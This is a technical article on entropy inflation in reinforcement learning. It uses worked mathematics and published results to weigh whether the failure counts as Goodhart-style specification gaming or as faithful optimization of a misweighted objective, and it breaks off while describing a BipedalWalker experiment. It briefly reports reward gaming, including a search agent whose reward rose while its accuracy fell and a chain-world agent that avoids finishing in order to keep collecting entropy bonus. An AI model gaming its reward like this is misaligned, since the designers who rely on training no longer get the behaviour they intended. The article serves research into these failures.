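# Entropy inflation in reinforcement learning: Goodhart's law or faithful optimization of a misweighted objective?

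## The entropy bonus and the two ways of describing its failure

Entropy inflation is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system's behaviour becomes or stays so random that its performance on the task suffers. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Many such algorithms maximize the reward plus a weighted bonus for randomness, which keeps the system trying different actions. Sometimes the bonus outweighs the reward, and training produces a system that acts almost at random.

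Some people call this outcome a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once it is optimized. A proxy is a quantity that people pursue because they think it stands for, or leads to, something else they want. On this view, randomness was a proxy for useful experimentation, and training produced only the randomness. Others reply that training optimized the formula as written and that the designer gave the entropy bonus too much weight. The first view suggests fixing the run by replacing the bonus with a better proxy, while the second suggests lowering the weight and training again.

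### Policy, reward and return

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, or state. In current systems it is usually a neural network. At each step the system draws an action from the policy, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The return is the total reward from some step onwards, often with later rewards discounted, and the standard aim is a policy with the highest possible expected return. The training algorithm does the maximizing by changing the network's parameters, and the policy is the result.

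Language models fit the same scheme. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy as the language model itself. The reward typically comes once, at the end, such as a 1 for a correct final answer. Only the model's choice of tokens is random, because adding a given token to a given text always gives the same result.

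### Entropy and the stated objective

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's action probabilities are. For a single state, it is H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all possible actions. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K actions are equally likely.

Take a task with one step and four actions, A to D. Action A earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. With only one step, the return is simply the reward. The designer writes down the stated objective

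J = R + αH,

where R is the expected reward and α, the entropy weight, is a number that the designer chooses. The table gives the value of J for four policies at three weights.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | R | H | J at α = 0.1 | J at α = 1 | J at α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.389 | 1.636 | 7.181 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.940 | 0.794 | 1.640 | 5.402 |
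| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.168 | 0.987 | 1.138 | 1.809 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At α = 0.1, the policies rank in the order of their rewards. At α = 1, the policy that picks A seven times in ten scores slightly higher than the uniform one, and both beat the policy that never fails. At α = 5, the order is reversed, and the uniform policy scores highest by a wide margin while earning a quarter of the available reward.

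The entropy term depends only on the probabilities, not on which actions have them. A policy that put 0.70 on the worthless action B and 0.10 on each of the others would have an entropy of 0.940, the same as the second policy in the table, but its expected reward would be 0.10.

For tasks with many steps, the objective sums the reward and the weighted entropy over all steps. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) write it this way in *Soft Actor-Critic* and call the entropy weight, α, the temperature. As α goes to zero, the objective becomes ordinary reward maximization. They also point out that a designer can divide the rewards by α instead of multiplying the entropy by it. So whether a weight of 0.01 is large or small depends on the size of the rewards.

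### Why designers added the bonus

The entropy bonus is older than deep learning. In *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Williams and Peng (1991) searched for the optima of several test functions with variants of REINFORCE, an early learning algorithm. One variant, which also tried to maximize entropy, did especially well on the more hierarchically organized tasks.

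In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) credited Williams and Peng for the technique and used it in A3C, an algorithm that learned Atari games from many copies of the system playing in parallel. They found that adding the policy's entropy to the objective improved exploration "by discouraging premature convergence to suboptimal deterministic policies". Exploration means trying actions whose results could improve the learner's later actions.

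Suppose that in the four-action task, action B now earns 0.5 while A still earns 1, and the first few trials happen to include B but not A. Training raises the probability of B, which makes A even less likely to be tried, and the policy can settle on B for good. An entropy bonus works against this because H falls towards zero as B becomes certain. Mnih and colleagues gave the bonus little weight, setting α to 0.01 for Atari and a car-racing simulator and to 0.0001 for tasks with continuous movements.

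Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes entropy part of the objective. Haarnoja and colleagues, whose soft actor-critic algorithm takes this approach, state the aim as "to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible". They contrast this with methods such as A3C, which they say use entropy only as a regularizer, a term that steadies learning. They still want entropy partly for exploration. They also say that a policy trained this way spreads its probability over several equally good actions instead of fixing on one, and that earlier work had found such policies robust to errors in the model of the environment. When they evaluated their own policies, however, they removed the randomness by taking the average action, which generally earned a higher return.

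Researchers later used entropy for more than exploration. In a review of the field, *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) finds that it is also used to smooth policies, to choose among behaviours that all fit an expert's demonstrations, and to diagnose failure. Taricco concludes that the same term can help in one setting and do harm in another.

### Entropy collapse and the revival of the bonus

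Designers added the bonus to guard against entropy collapse, the opposite of inflation. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) defines collapse as a large drop in entropy during training that ends at a very low level. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) explains the drop as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of whatever succeeded, which concentrates the policy. The policy then samples fewer alternatives and finds fewer new successes, so the next round of training reinforces an even narrower set.

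Entropy collapse became a pressing problem when researchers began training reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each one against the rest. Once entropy has collapsed, the answers are nearly alike and earn the same reward, which leaves no differences in reward to learn from.

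This brought the entropy bonus back. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of the reasoning model Skywork-OR1 added an entropy term after seeing entropy drop rapidly in preliminary runs. They compared weights of 0.001 and 0.005, and the larger weight held off the collapse better and gave higher accuracy on test problems. But in an experiment in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), an ordinary bonus didn't prolong improvement. Plain GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps. With the bonus, entropy began to swing drastically at around the same point, and the test scores of both runs stopped improving at about the same step.

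In 2025, Cui and colleagues gave researchers another reason to worry about lost entropy. They found that a model's performance rises as its entropy falls, following the curve performance = b − a·exp(H), where H is entropy and a and b are fitted to the data. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports the formula. Because H cannot go below zero, the curve implies that performance cannot rise above b − a, so gains end when entropy reaches zero. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) draws on theoretical work to argue that entropy collapse also reduces the diversity of a model's outputs and limits the size of later training updates.

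Some researchers doubt that low entropy does so much damage. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models of two sizes. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, and its models still scored 61.0% and 71.0% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The paper calls the overall level of entropy "an ambiguous diagnostic rather than an objective to maximize". Yang and colleagues likewise observe that language models have reached strong results with and without an explicit entropy bonus.

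### What entropy inflation looks like

Inflation first shows up on the entropy curve, which climbs towards its ceiling while the task reward stalls or falls and the model's sampled answers go from varied to incoherent. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a bonus with a weight of 0.05 degraded a language model's policy into a uniform distribution over its vocabulary. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, so its entropy ceiling is ln 152,064, or about 11.93. Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that in normal use, fewer than five tokens on average have a probability above one in a million, whereas a uniform policy gives every token a probability of about one in 152,000.

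A stray token does little harm in a short reply but more in an 8,000-token derivation, because every later step depends on it.

Entropy inflation also happens outside language models. Haarnoja and colleagues varied the scale of the rewards while training a simulated walking robot. When the rewards were small relative to the entropy term, the policy became nearly uniform and failed to exploit the rewards. When the rewards were large, the policy learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and got stuck in a poor solution.

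Terminology for this failure varies. Verma calls it "entropy explosion", as does *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), which describes noise overwhelming the training signal until learning becomes unstable. Hu and colleagues title their plot of a policy becoming uniform "entropy collapse", a term that elsewhere means a loss of entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* also uses "entropy explosion" for training that relied on Clip-Higher, a different remedy for collapse that loosens the cap on how fast a token's probability may grow. Entropy can therefore become too high without an entropy bonus, but the dispute about gaming concerns only runs whose objective includes one.

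### The two descriptions as arguments

Verma explicitly describes the failure as gaming. Verma tried an entropy bonus after training collapsed for a search agent, a language model that looks things up to answer questions. The book says that when the bonus is too large, the model learns to increase its reward by becoming as uncertain as it can: "It games the entropy bonus exactly the way it gamed the behavioral reward". The comparison is to an earlier episode in which the agent's reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell.

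Spelled out, the gaming argument runs as follows.

1. The designer wanted exploration and put entropy into the objective as a means to it.
2. The trained policy has high entropy, but its random actions turn up nothing that improves later behaviour. The entropy came without the exploration.
3. When training raises a stand-in for a goal and the goal does not follow, training has gamed a proxy.
4. Therefore entropy inflation is the gaming of a proxy. It belongs under Goodhart's law and under specification gaming, which is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving what the designer intended. (Many papers call specification gaming "reward hacking".)

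Haarnoja and colleagues treat the same kind of failure quite differently, without speaking of exploitation when their policy becomes uniform. They explain that the reward scale acts as the inverse of the temperature, report that it was the only setting that needed tuning in practice, and recommend adjusting it for each task. One can reconstruct the argument from faithful optimization from that advice.

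1. The stated objective was the sum R + αH, at the weight that the designer chose.
2. Training maximized that sum. At the chosen weight, a noisy policy scores higher than a policy that does the task well.
3. Training that maximizes the stated objective games nothing.
4. Therefore nobody and nothing gamed the bonus. The fault was misweighting: the objective contained the right terms with the wrong relative weights.

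Both arguments are valid in form, so anyone who grants the premises has to grant the conclusion. The conclusions contradict each other. Either at least one premise is false, or the two sides mean different things by "gaming". Between them the arguments rest on these claims:

- A noisy policy really does have the highest value of R + αH at the weights that produce inflation. The formula alone can settle this.
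- Training reached the noisy policy by maximizing that sum. Practical algorithms take small steps on estimates of the objective, and they differ in whether they credit an action for the entropy it leads to later.
- The designer valued entropy only as a means to exploration, and did not also want random behaviour for its own sake or for some other benefit.
- The extra entropy brought no exploration. Testing this takes a measure of exploration that is separate from entropy.
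- The objective had the right terms, so that some other value of α would have produced a policy that explores and also does the task.
- "Gaming" covers every case in which a proxy rises without its goal, as the first argument assumes, or else it excludes every case in which training maximizes the objective as written, as the second assumes. Published definitions of Goodhart's law and reward hacking bear on which usage is right.

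## What the sum of reward and entropy asks for

The argument from faithful optimization holds only if a noisy policy scores highest under R + αH. It fails if the policy is noisy only because training got stuck. For a task with a single decision, one can calculate the best policy exactly, and the result carries over to longer tasks, including writing an answer token by token.

### The best policy for a single choice

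If each action a earns a reward r(a) and has probability p(a), the stated objective written out in full is

J = Σ p(a) r(a) − α Σ p(a) ln p(a).

The policy with the highest J gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/α):

p*(a) = exp(r(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(r(a)/α).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of both sides and rearrange, which gives r(a) = α ln p*(a) + α ln Z. Substituting this for r(a) in the objective gives

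J = α ln Z − α Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/p*(a)].

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are identical. So J reaches its maximum, α ln Z, only when p equals p*. *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same KL argument for tasks with many steps.

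Under this formula, if one action's reward is d higher than another's, the best policy picks it exp(d/α) times as often. For a difference of 1, that is about 2.7 times as often at α = 1 and 22,026 times at α = 0.1. An exponential never reaches zero, so at any positive α the best policy gives every action some probability, however low its reward. In the earlier four-action task, the best policy at α = 1 picks the good action with probability 0.475 and scores 1.744, more than any of the four policies in the table.

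### One good action among many

Now let one action earn 1 and the other K − 1 earn nothing. The best policy picks the good action with probability

P = e^(1/α) / (e^(1/α) + K − 1).

At α = 0.1, e^(1/α) is about 22,026. With K = 4, the worthless actions add 3 to the denominator, and P is 0.9999. With K = 152,064, the vocabulary size of Qwen2.5-7B, they add 152,063, and P drops to about 0.127. Each worthless token has a probability of about one in 174,000, but together they account for the remaining 0.873.

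This mostly random policy has an expected reward of 0.127 and an entropy of 10.80, so it scores 0.127 + 0.1 × 10.80 = 1.207. The policy that always picks the good token scores 1. Even the uniform policy, which picks the good token once in 152,064 tries on average, scores 1.193. If training had produced the policy that always picks the good token, it would have failed to maximize the stated objective.

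P crosses 1/2 when e^(1/α) = K − 1, or α = 1/ln(K − 1), which is 0.910 for four actions and 0.0838 for the full vocabulary.

| α | P with 4 actions | P with 152,064 actions | Highest J with 152,064 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0000 | 0.9997 | 1.000 |
| 0.07 | 1.0000 | 0.913 | 1.006 |
| 0.0838 | 1.0000 | 0.500 | 1.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.127 | 1.207 |
| 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.001 | 2.387 |

The tipping point changes slowly with the number of actions, because it depends on the logarithm of K. Near the tipping point, small changes in the weight greatly change the best policy. With the full vocabulary, the best policy almost never errs at α = 0.05 but usually errs at α = 0.1. The tipping point also scales with the reward, so it would be ten times lower if a correct token earned 0.1 instead of 1.

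Researchers knew of this problem before they applied reinforcement learning to reasoning models. *Path Consistency Learning in Tsallis Entropy Regularized MDPs* (2018) says the main drawback of policies of this exponential form is that, when there are many actions, the bad ones together receive enough probability to hurt the reward. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) contrast the roughly ten actions of an Atari game with the roughly 150,000 tokens of a language model. Random moves in the game usually lead to another playable position, whereas only a tiny fraction of the tokens make sense at any point in a text.

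Vocabulary size matters because entropy does not distinguish between tokens. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, write the objective more generally as reward minus α times the KL divergence from a reference policy. If the reference is uniform over a vocabulary of K tokens, that divergence equals ln K − H, so the penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus, apart from a constant. Maximizing R + αH therefore means earning reward while staying close to a policy that gives every token the same probability.

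With a different reference policy p₀, the best probabilities are proportional to p₀(a) exp(r(a)/α). Suppose the reference is a pretrained language model that already gives the good token a probability of 0.1. At α = 0.1, the best policy then picks that token with probability 0.9996, however many other tokens there are.

### Answers of many tokens

A language model earns its reward for a whole answer. Suppose that an answer has T tokens and that exactly one of the K^T possible answers earns 1. The entropy of the whole answer is the sum of the entropies at each token, averaged over the texts that the policy produces. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* defines the entropy term as this sum. The task then amounts to a single choice among K^T answers, and the tipping point falls to about

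α = 1/(T ln K).

For the Qwen vocabulary and T = 1,000, that is about 0.00008. The change is also far more abrupt than for a single token. The best policy goes from almost certainly right at α = 0.00008 to almost certainly wrong at α = 0.00009.

One wrong token forfeits the reward, so choosing every later token at random loses nothing more, and each of those tokens adds α ln K to the score. At α = 0.001, this comes to about 0.012 per token, or 11.9 over the 999 tokens that remain after the first. A mistake at the first token therefore adds almost twelve times as much to the score as a correct answer does.

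Real questions have many acceptable answers, which raises the tipping point, but it stays small. With M correct answers, it is about 1/(T ln K − ln M). If any of five tokens is acceptable at every position, the tipping point rises from 0.000084 to 0.000097. With a thousand acceptable tokens at every position, it is 0.0002.

*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* derives a similar quantity while proving an upper bound on how far a policy can fall short of the best return once training with the bonus has nearly converged. The bound includes a bias of α(T ln K − ln M), where M is the number of optimal answers. In the example here, the bias equals 1, the entire reward for a correct answer, at the tipping point. In the paper's synthetic task with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when optimal actions were much rarer.

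### Sums, averages and the meaning of a weight

Many training objectives average entropy over the tokens of an answer instead of summing it. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines its entropy bonus this way. If the reward is unchanged, each token's entropy has a weight of α/T, where T is the answer length. The length then cancels out, and the tipping point returns to about 1/ln K, or 0.084, for an answer of any length.

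The balance between reward and entropy also depends on whether the reward part of the objective is divided by the answer's length, as it is in GRPO. Dividing both parts by length leaves their balance unchanged, and for answers of equal length the tipping point is again 1/(T ln K). Dr.GRPO, the variant Jiang and colleagues build on, removes the division from the reward part.

For a weight of 0.005 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the best policy depends on what the objective averages over tokens. If it averages both reward and entropy, the weight is about 60 times the tipping point, and the best policy is noise. If it averages only the entropy, the weight is about 17 times too small for noise to be best, because the uniform policy gains 0.06 from its entropy and gives up a reward of 1. The same α in two papers may therefore define quite different problems. Taricco similarly lists token entropy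 and the diversity of complete responses as separate quantities with different uses.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialized in mathematics, with an entropy weight of 0.005. By step 40, the model's distribution over the first token was nearly uniform, and its answers had become mostly meaningless strings. With a weight of 0.001, entropy did not explode.

The best policy in the example cannot explain this difference, because it is the same at both weights. A correct answer scores highest if only the entropy is averaged, and noise scores highest if both parts are averaged and the answer is a thousand tokens long. The course of training must therefore have mattered too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model's initial probabilities were so concentrated that flattening them greatly increased entropy, and that uncertainty early in an answer then spread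 to later tokens.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of length more directly. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with and without an entropy bonus and varied the maximum number of tokens it could generate. The tasks were MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target.

With short token limits, 512 for MATH and 32 for Countdown, entropy bonus weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. At 4,096 tokens and above, every weight tested lowered accuracy on MATH. On Countdown, a weight of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points even at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens the drop was 64.1 points, from 64.12% without a bonus to almost zero.

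Huang and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. If the bonus moves a total probability of ε onto invalid tokens at each step, an answer of T tokens stays coherent with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, that is 97% at 32 tokens but under 2% at 4,096. Like the calculation for summed entropy, the measurements show that a weight that is harmless for short answers can ruin long ones. They do not show that the damaged policies were the best ones under the stated objective, because Huang and colleagues compared accuracy, not the sum of reward and entropy.

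### How much return the bonus can cost

In tasks with many steps, an action affects which states come next and how much entropy is available there. Nachum and colleagues show that the best policy still has the exponential form, but the exponent now includes future reward and entropy. An action's probability is proportional to exp([r + γV*(s′)]/α), where s′ is the next state, V*(s′) is the highest total of reward and weighted entropy attainable from there, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks future reward and entropy for each step of delay. An action can therefore become likely because it leads to states that permit a lot of randomness.

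There is a limit to the harm. Cen, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*, show that the best policy under the combined objective loses at most

α ln K / (1 − γ)

of task return compared with the policy that maximizes return alone. The proof is short. The policy that is best for the sum scores at least as high on the sum as the policy that is best for return. The latter's entropy cannot be negative, so its score on the sum is at least its return. Any return that the first policy gives up must therefore come back as weighted entropy. Entropy is at most ln K per step, and with discounting the steps add up to 1/(1 − γ).

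With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100. With α = 0.01 and four actions, the bonus can lower the return by at most 1.4. With the Qwen vocabulary, it can lower it by up to 11.9. If α rises to 0.1 with that vocabulary, the limit is 119, which exceeds the highest possible return, so the guarantee excludes no outcome. This happens once α ln K reaches 1, which is almost exactly the tipping point in the single-choice example.

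For small weights, the actual loss is usually much lower than the general limit. Müller and Cayci prove that it shrinks exponentially in 1/α, at a rate that depends on the problem. In the example with four actions and α = 0.1, the loss is 0.00014, about a thousandth of that limit. So for a fixed task, some weight is always low enough to make the policy that maximizes the sum nearly optimal for reward alone. With a huge vocabulary or a long answer, that weight may be very low.

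Tasks that end when the agent succeeds pose a further problem, because the agent then stops receiving the entropy bonus. With four possible moves and γ = 0.99, moving at random forever is worth up to 138.6α. When α is above 0.0072, that is more than a reward of 1 for reaching the goal immediately.

Choe and Kim (2024), in *Maximum Entropy On-Policy Actor-Critic via Entropy Advantage Estimation*, saw this behaviour in a small grid world where the agent had to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. They added entropy to the reward with weights of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. The agent acted almost deterministically when the weight was low and wandered indefinitely when it was high. To address this, they estimated the values of reward and entropy separately, which let them discount later entropy more heavily.

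### Control tasks that need precise actions

The policy that maximizes the sum of reward and entropy can be a bad one even without a large vocabulary. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) studies physical control, where a vehicle or robot sometimes has only a narrow range of safe actions. A policy that keeps to that range has low entropy, while a policy that has already failed can act at random without making things worse.

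Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step task in which every action is a number between −1 and 1. At the start, a negative number leads to a good state and a positive number to a bad one. In the good state, an action between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1, and any other action gives −20. In the bad state, every action gives −1. To maximize reward, the agent should go to the good state and choose an action between −0.1 and 0.1.

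At α = 1, the bad state scores higher on the combined objective. Aiming at a tenth of the range lowers entropy by ln 10, or 2.30, compared with acting at random, but raises the reward by only 2. The order reverses when α is below about 0.87. But Zhang and colleagues show that for any given weight, the rewards can be chosen so that the bad state scores higher again.

Zhang and colleagues ran soft actor-critic, the maximum-entropy algorithm, on this task, and it settled in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. PPO, run without an entropy bonus, learned the correct choice. Soft actor-critic's policy leaned further toward the bad state than the exact optimum at α = 1, which would still enter the good state about 43% of the time. This is partly because soft actor-critic drew its actions from a bell curve. In the good state, that curve has to be much narrower than the safe range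 to keep its tails away from the penalty of 20, which reduces its entropy. They calculate that, under the combined objective, the lost entropy lowers the value of heading for the good state from −0.60 to −1.70, while the value of heading for the bad state falls only from −0.30 to −0.49.

The paper's main theorem generalizes the example. Given any task and any state in it, one can insert extra states that make the policy that is best for reward plus entropy behave in any chosen way at the original state, without changing the policy that is best for reward alone. Doing this at every state can make the policy that is best for reward plus entropy earn as little as the worst policy in the original task. Zhang and colleagues stress that the algorithm converges to this policy, so better exploration or more data would not help.

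They then compared soft actor-critic (α = 0.2) with PPO on six simulated tasks, using five random seeds. Soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on three tasks with demanding dynamics: steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadrotor along a path and walking with a four-legged robot. It did much better on the other three: balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall and hopping on one leg.

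Soft actor-critic learned to fly a quadrotor well under simplified physics. It failed every time under realistic physics, where the policy had to control all four rotors, while PPO could succeed from the same starting conditions.

The two algorithms differ in more than entropy, so comparing them cannot by itself show that entropy was the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the same data to train two estimates of how good each action was, one that included future entropy and one that did not. In a state where the vehicle was about to leave the path, the estimate with entropy favoured an action that took it further off, while the estimate without entropy favoured a small range of actions that would steer it back. Since the data already contained what the policy needed, a lack of exploration is an unlikely cause of that mistake.

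They also modified soft actor-critic to use the estimate without entropy wherever the two differed greatly. The table gives average scores and standard deviations for three of the tasks. Higher scores are better.

| Version of soft actor-critic | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, α = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| Automatically adjusted weight | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
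| Entropy ignored where estimates disagree | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

The modification nearly halved the quadrotor's penalty and made its results much more consistent. The vehicle's scores also improved, but they varied so much that the evidence is weaker. Adjusting one weight for all states helped the vehicle but hurt the quadrotor, and it still did not surpass PPO across the demanding tasks. The modification also improved the scores of soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, on both tasks.

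The distortion was useful on the hopping task. Entropy led the robot to lean forward when its current estimates favoured a more stable pose, and this risky move later brought higher rewards. On the wall task, PPO got stuck directly in front of the wall, while entropy pushed soft actor-critic towards the ends, where it found a way around.

### The stated problem and the intended one

The strongest case for faithful optimization is therefore mathematical. An almost completely random policy can be optimal for the objective the designer wrote, even when a policy that always succeeds is available. Whether it is optimal in a particular run also depends on the reward scale, the number of actions, the length of the task and how the code averages its terms, so the reported value of α is not enough to tell.

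We cannot tell from R + αH whether the designer meant to pose that problem, because its maximum is the same whether the designer valued randomness for its own sake or only hoped that it would lead to exploration. If a designer kept a weight of 0.1 when moving from a game with four actions to a language model, the formula would stay the same, but the best policy would go from choosing correctly 9,999 times in 10,000 to about one time in eight.

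## Whether training really maximizes the stated sum

Training takes small steps based on estimates rather than calculating the best policy for R + αH. It can therefore end in noise whether or not the sum favours noise.

Some widely used updates do not maximize any objective, even without an entropy bonus. In the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction that increases the expected discounted return, the update for step t is weighted by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Many modern algorithms leave that weight out. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that the average of the resulting updates need not be the gradient of any function. On some tasks, even exact updates move the policy towards the worst possible policy. The omission makes no difference when γ is 1, as it usually is when a language model earns one reward for a whole answer.

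Entropy bonuses add a discrepancy of their own, because many algorithms leave later entropy out of the calculation.

### Entropy cost and entropy reward

Soft actor-critic and similar algorithms train a policy together with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows action a in state s. Entropy can enter the update of the policy, the update of the estimate, or both. The policy update raises

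Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) + αH(π(·|s)),

averaged over states that the system has visited. Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and H(π(·|s)) is the policy's entropy there. If entropy appears nowhere else, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards

r + γQ(s′, a′),

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call this form an entropy cost. It pushes up entropy at the current step, but no action gets credit for entropy that comes later. With an entropy reward, training moves the estimate towards

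r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + αH(π(·|s′))]

instead. The next state's entropy now counts like any other reward. Since Q(s′, a′) already includes the entropy of the steps after that, credit also reaches actions taken long before.

Algorithms that learn directly from sampled returns have the same two forms. For a uniform reference policy, the entropy-cost update in Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, amounts to

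∇ log π(a|s) · [return − V(s)] + α∇H(π(·|s)),

where V(s) is the return expected from state s and ∇ marks the direction of steepest increase. They call this version "naive" and compare it with a "proper" one whose return includes later entropy. A3C, the Atari algorithm, uses the naive version. So does a language model's training code if it adds token entropy to the loss and treats the sampled text as fixed when it differentiates.

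Entropy can therefore inflate in two ways. The policy can act randomly at a step where the bonus outweighs the loss from doing so. It can also steer towards situations where mistakes do little harm or the episode lasts longer. Both forms of the bonus allow the first, but only an entropy reward allows the second. The policy steers in this way in Zhang and colleagues' two-step control task, where it heads for the bad state.

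Entropy can still affect where a policy goes because it changes how much task reward the policy gets. A robot with noisy steps falls less often on a wide path than along a ledge, so it gets more task reward on the wide path, and training favours that path.

The difference can be very large for long answers. In the earlier 1,000-token example, with the Qwen vocabulary and one correct answer, the tipping point for summed entropy was about 0.00008. An entropy cost gives the first token no credit for the randomness of the 999 that follow. Each token is then a single choice between a correct token, worth the chance of completing the answer correctly, and wrong tokens worth nothing. At α = 0.04, nearly 500 times the tipping point for summed entropy, working backwards from the last token shows that exact updates settle on a policy that writes the whole correct answer with probability 0.998.

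An algorithm with an entropy cost does not maximize the summed objective, even if its designer wrote that sum down, but it can still produce noise. If training never samples a correct answer, the rewards provide no evidence that any token is better than another, and the entropy cost pushes every distribution towards uniform.

An entropy reward does not necessarily do harm either. Schulman and colleagues compared the naive and proper versions on Atari games with three random seeds, using settings tuned for the naive version. The proper version performed equally well or possibly better.

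### An agent that gains by never finishing

Yu and colleagues built a small task that shows steering clearly. An agent starts at the left end of a chain of five nodes and moves left or right. It receives a reward of −0.05 for each step until it reaches the right end, where the episode finishes. It moves right only if its action, a number between −1 and 1, is at least 0.8, so an agent that acts at random moves right one time in ten.

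For continuous actions, entropy depends on the width of the range the policy uses. A uniform choice over a range of width w has entropy ln w, which is negative if w is below 1. The full range here has width 2, so its entropy is ln 2, or about 0.7. With α = 0.2, the entropy bonus is about 0.14 per step. After the step penalty of 0.05, the agent gains about 0.09 for every step it takes without finishing.

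A policy that goes straight to the right end loses at most 0.20 in total. A policy that picks uniformly among the numbers that move it left never finishes. Avoiding the exit lowers its entropy a little, but it still gains 0.068 per step, which adds up to about 6.8 with the paper's discount factor of 0.99. Episodes stop after 50 steps, but training treats the cutoff as an interruption and still counts the rewards that would have followed.

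Yu and colleagues ran three algorithms on the chain, with nine random seeds each and otherwise identical settings:

- SAC is ordinary soft actor-critic, with entropy in both the policy update and the value estimates.
- SACLite removes entropy from the value estimates, which leaves only an entropy cost.
- SACZero keeps the entropy reward but subtracts its running average, so that an average step brings no bonus.

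With α fixed at 0.2, SAC made hardly any progress, and its value estimates kept rising as it collected more entropy. SACLite and SACZero learned to reach the end. The sum is larger if the agent never finishes, and SAC learned not to finish, so the premise that training maximizes the sum holds here.

Yu and colleagues call this side effect "reward inflation", because entropy adds to the rewards before an episode ends but not after. If entropy is negative, each further step instead carries a penalty, and the agent may end an episode too early.

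To check the role of the ending, they changed the chain so that the agent could stay at the right-hand node indefinitely. All three algorithms then reached the best possible result, 47 of 50 steps at that node. Adding the same amount to every step no longer gave the agent a reason to avoid the node.

Many versions of soft actor-critic (SAC) adjust the entropy weight α during training, lowering it while entropy is above a chosen target and raising it while entropy is below. On the original chain, SAC with an adjustable weight eventually finished every time, but it took longer than the other two. The preference for staying away reverses only when αH drops below 0.05. At full entropy, this requires α to fall from 0.2 to about 0.072.

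Choe and Kim, whose grid-world agent wandered indefinitely at high entropy weights, built on this analysis. They found that applying a lower discount factor only to entropy reduced the inflation and made the result less sensitive to α. With four equally likely moves, lowering that factor from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the value of endless wandering from 138.6α to 13.9α. At a discount factor of zero, later entropy would not count.

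### The robot that did the splits

The best-known result in Yu and colleagues' paper is a failure in BipedalWalker, a simulation in which a two-legged robot crosses uneven ground. The robot earns 300 points for covering the whole course, spread evenly over the distance. It loses 100 points if it falls, which ends the episode. Episodes can otherwise last 1,600 steps. Yu and colleagues trained each algorithm for 5 million steps with nine seeds, starting α at 1 and letting it adjust.

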